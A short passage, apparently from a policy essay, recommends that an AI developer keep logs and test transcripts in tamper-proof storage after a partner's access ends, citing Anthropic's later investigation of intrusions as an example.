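The developer should keep its logs and test transcripts long after access ends, stored where the partner can't alter them. Anthropic could investigate its April intrusions in July only because it still had the records.
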